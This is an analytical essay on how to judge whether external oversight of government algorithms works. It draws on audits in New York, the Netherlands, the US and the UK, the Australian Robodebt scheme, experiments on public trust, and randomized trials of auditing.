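Audit offices often measure their success by how many recommendations agencies accept. The New York City Comptroller, whose office is separate from the state comptroller's, made 134 recommendations on all subjects in the 2024 financial year. Agencies agreed to carry out 74% of them in full and another 10% in part. These figures cover only what agencies promised to do. The Comptroller keeps a public tracker to monitor what they do afterwards.

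A follow-up audit is a better test of whether oversight works. In 2023 the State Comptroller criticised how New York City's agencies governed AI, and his staff later checked what had changed. By April 2026 the city had only partly implemented his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks, but it still had no complete list of its AI tools, no consistent standards and no formal process for complaints from the public. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

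The city also had until June 2026 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would evaluate tools and handle complaints. In July, officials said they had budgeted for six positions, but by late August they had announced nothing further. Measuring oversight by the number of laws passed would show progress here, even though no tools had been examined.

The Netherlands Court of Audit uses a stricter standard. Its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) tracks shortcomings in a ministry's management from year to year and counts one as resolved only when the measures against it work. It also records whether the minister made progress on the unresolved ones. The shortcomings in that report concern purchasing and IT, but the same method would suit algorithms. Bias in an agency's algorithm would count as unresolved until a new test showed less of it, even if the agency had written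 a bias policy.

Auditors in Washington and London have concentrated on whether governments know which AI systems they have. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15, and made 35 recommendations.

The British House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the national algorithm register had only 33 records in January 2025. By mid-2026 it had 133. The committee's criticism may have helped, but the government had already made registration compulsory for its departments, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. Nobody can separate the two effects without a similar register that the committee had not criticised. The increase also does not show whether any of the tools became safer.

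### Robodebt: found early, stopped late

Australia's Robodebt scheme allows a test of the whole oversight process because several bodies examined the same system. A computer compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with their annual income from tax records. The central fault was that, if someone could not supply old payslips, the system often divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed that they had earned that amount every fortnight.

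Suppose someone was unemployed and on benefits for half a year, then found work and earned A$26,000 in the other half. Averaged over the year, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight on benefits, when the person had earned nothing in those fortnights. It would then demand repayment, even though the person had reported everything correctly.

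| When | Who | What they concluded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The social services department's own lawyers | Averaging did not fit the law | The government went ahead |
| From March 2017 | A member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Averaged income did not prove a debt | The department accepted the result in those cases and kept averaging in others |
| April 2017 | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Letters were unclear and the system was hard to use | The department improved the system but kept averaging |
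| June 2017 | A Senate committee | The government should suspend the scheme | It did not |
| November 2019 | Federal Court | A debt based on averaging was not valid, which the government conceded | The government had just announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone |
| July 2023 | Royal commission | The scheme was "neither fair nor legal" | The government accepted most of the recommendations, fully or in principle |

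By the measures above, coverage was good, as three outside bodies had looked at Robodebt within a year of its full launch. Detection was mixed, because the tribunal member Terry Carney identified the legal fault almost at once, while the Ombudsman focused on how the department treated people and did not find the averaging unlawful. The royal commission later concluded that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. An overseer that relies on an agency's account of the law can therefore investigate thoroughly and still miss that a scheme is unlawful.

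The process failed at correction because it helped individual claimants while letting the scheme continue for everyone else. A tribunal decision settled one person's debt and did not bind the department in other cases. The tribunal did not normally publish decisions at this level, so a claimant in Perth could not learn that someone in Sydney had won with the same argument. The department could have appealed, but a loss might have created a public precedent. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019, the department reduced it to zero, which left the judges little to decide.

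The government stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt about 32 months after the first of Carney's decisions. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this and had to pay it back. An overseer with the power to suspend debt notices while a court decided the legal question could have prevented much of that, depending on how quickly the court acted.

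An easier remedy would have been to make the department respond to the tribunal's reasoning. An agency that loses several cases on the same ground could be required to appeal or change its practice for everybody within a fixed time. The royal commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions with wider implications, which would at least let lawyers and journalists notice a pattern.

Reconstructions like this rely on hindsight. The 2014 legal advice looks decisive today, but it was one document in a large department, and some officials later argued that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. People also reconstruct disasters more often than successes. If an ombudsman quietly persuaded another agency to drop a similar plan in 2015, no royal commission would have examined it. Robodebt therefore shows how oversight can fail at the last step, but not how often it does.

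### Why trust is a poor measure

Governments often cite public trust as a reason for overseeing AI, but experiments give two reasons to doubt that a rise in trust shows oversight is working.

Telling people about protections often has little effect on their trust. In *Do Citizens Trust Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?*, Kleizen and colleagues (2023) ran two online survey experiments in which members of the public read about government AI projects. Some also read about ethical measures such as legal compliance, limits on data collection, checks for discrimination and a human in the decision process. This information had little or no effect on their trust or their support for the project. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted their answers much better.

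Another experiment had a different result. Aoki (2021) asked people in Japan about using AI to draw up care plans for older people, and found that they trusted it more when told that humans would stay involved in the decision. The two studies used different countries, tasks and descriptions, so a familiar protection in a sensitive service may reassure people when a general list of ethical measures does not. Because both studies tested written descriptions, neither could show what happens to trust after people have dealt with an actual overseer for several years.

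The more serious problem is that people can trust a protection that does nothing. In a small study of 30 people, Eiband and colleagues (2019) compared real explanations of a system's recommendations with statements that looked like explanations but gave no useful information. Both produced similar levels of trust. Human reviewers often fail to catch a system's mistakes, so the participants in Aoki's experiment may have been reassured by something that would not have protected them.

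Good oversight can also reduce trust. Suppose one benefits office wrongly refuses 2% of claims, and only half of claimants say they trust it because an auditor publishes that figure. A second office wrongly refuses 8%, but nobody checks, and 70% of claimants say they trust it. A government that rewarded trust would copy the second office. It would learn more by asking whether people trust accurate systems more than inaccurate ones, and whether those who received a wrong decision knew where to complain and got it corrected.

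### Who checks the overseers?

One way to tell is to have another body repeat a sample of the overseer's work, as the New York audit did. Judged by its annual report alone, the department would have appeared to have reviewed 32 companies and found nearly all of them compliant.

New York City does something similar in a field unrelated to AI. Its Equal Employment Practices Commission audits how city agencies treat their staff and job applicants. The City Comptroller audited the commission, and the Comptroller's *Follow-Up Audit on the Equal Employment Practices Commission's Compliance* (2025) checked whether it had acted on three earlier recommendations. This shows that a government can examine an overseer without taking control of its judgements.

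Private auditors need checking most, because their clients usually choose and pay them. Mökander and Axente suggest an independent body to oversee ethics audits of automated systems. Such a body could license auditors, keep all their reports and redo some of the audits. But it would need access to the systems, and those covered by Local Law 144 often belong to a software supplier outside the city's authority. *Null Compliance* notes that employers and their auditors typically lack direct access to the supplier's training data.

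Overseers can check one another, as Laux proposes, so there need not be an endless chain of checkers. Publication makes this much easier, because anyone with the skill can repeat the work. But *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that auditors do not always have to disclose their reports, which also makes it harder for the profession to agree on standards. That paper publishes an audit of a system that the Dutch student finance agency had used to profile students. The audit groups similar cases without using anyone's ethnicity, then looks for groups that the algorithm treats differently. Other auditors can now use the method or show where it goes wrong.

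### Comparing places with and without oversight

The best evidence would come from comparing similar agencies, some with an external overseer and some without. No such study of government AI appears to exist. The Dutch and American audits show what overseers found, and Robodebt shows what happened when agencies ignored them, but neither shows how many people would have been harmed without oversight.

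Researchers have run trials of oversight in other fields. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government told some randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others had about a 4% chance of an audit. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. The promise of an audit reduced the share of spending that was unaccounted for by about eight percentage points.

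A second trial is closer to the problem with Local Law 144. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for a random half of the factories. The researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, and the factories polluted less.

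These trials are good evidence that external audits can change behaviour, and that it matters who pays the auditor. They don't show how large the effect would be for AI. People agree on what an engineer's measurements of a road or a chimney mean, but they disagree about what makes a welfare algorithm fair. An official who steals money knows he is doing it, but a welfare office may not know that its software is biased, so the threat of an audit may have less deliberate wrongdoing to deter.

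A government could run a similar trial when it introduces a new overseer. Few overseers can examine every city in their first year, so the government could pick 20 of 40 cities at random to be examined first and have the others examined a year later. Independent caseworkers would recheck a random sample of decisions from all 40, without knowing which cities the overseer had examined. They would need about 5,300 decisions from each group of cities to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful refusals from 4% to 3%, and more if decisions within a city tend to resemble one another. At half an hour per decision, rechecking all 10,600 would take one person about three years. A national government could afford that, though a single city probably could not.

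If inspectors found a dangerous fault in one of the first 20 cities, they would have to warn any other city that used the same software. This would make the two groups more alike and the effect of oversight harder to see, but withholding the warning to protect the experiment would be wrong.

General policy advice needs another method, because there is usually no second group to compare. For each plan it adopts, a health ministry could save the forecast made before outside experts reviewed the model and the one revised after their criticism. Once the real figures arrive, anyone can check which forecast was closer. If review made no difference, the revised forecast would have only about a 5% chance of being closer in at least eight cases out of ten, so such a result would be good evidence that outside review makes the ministry's forecasts more accurate.
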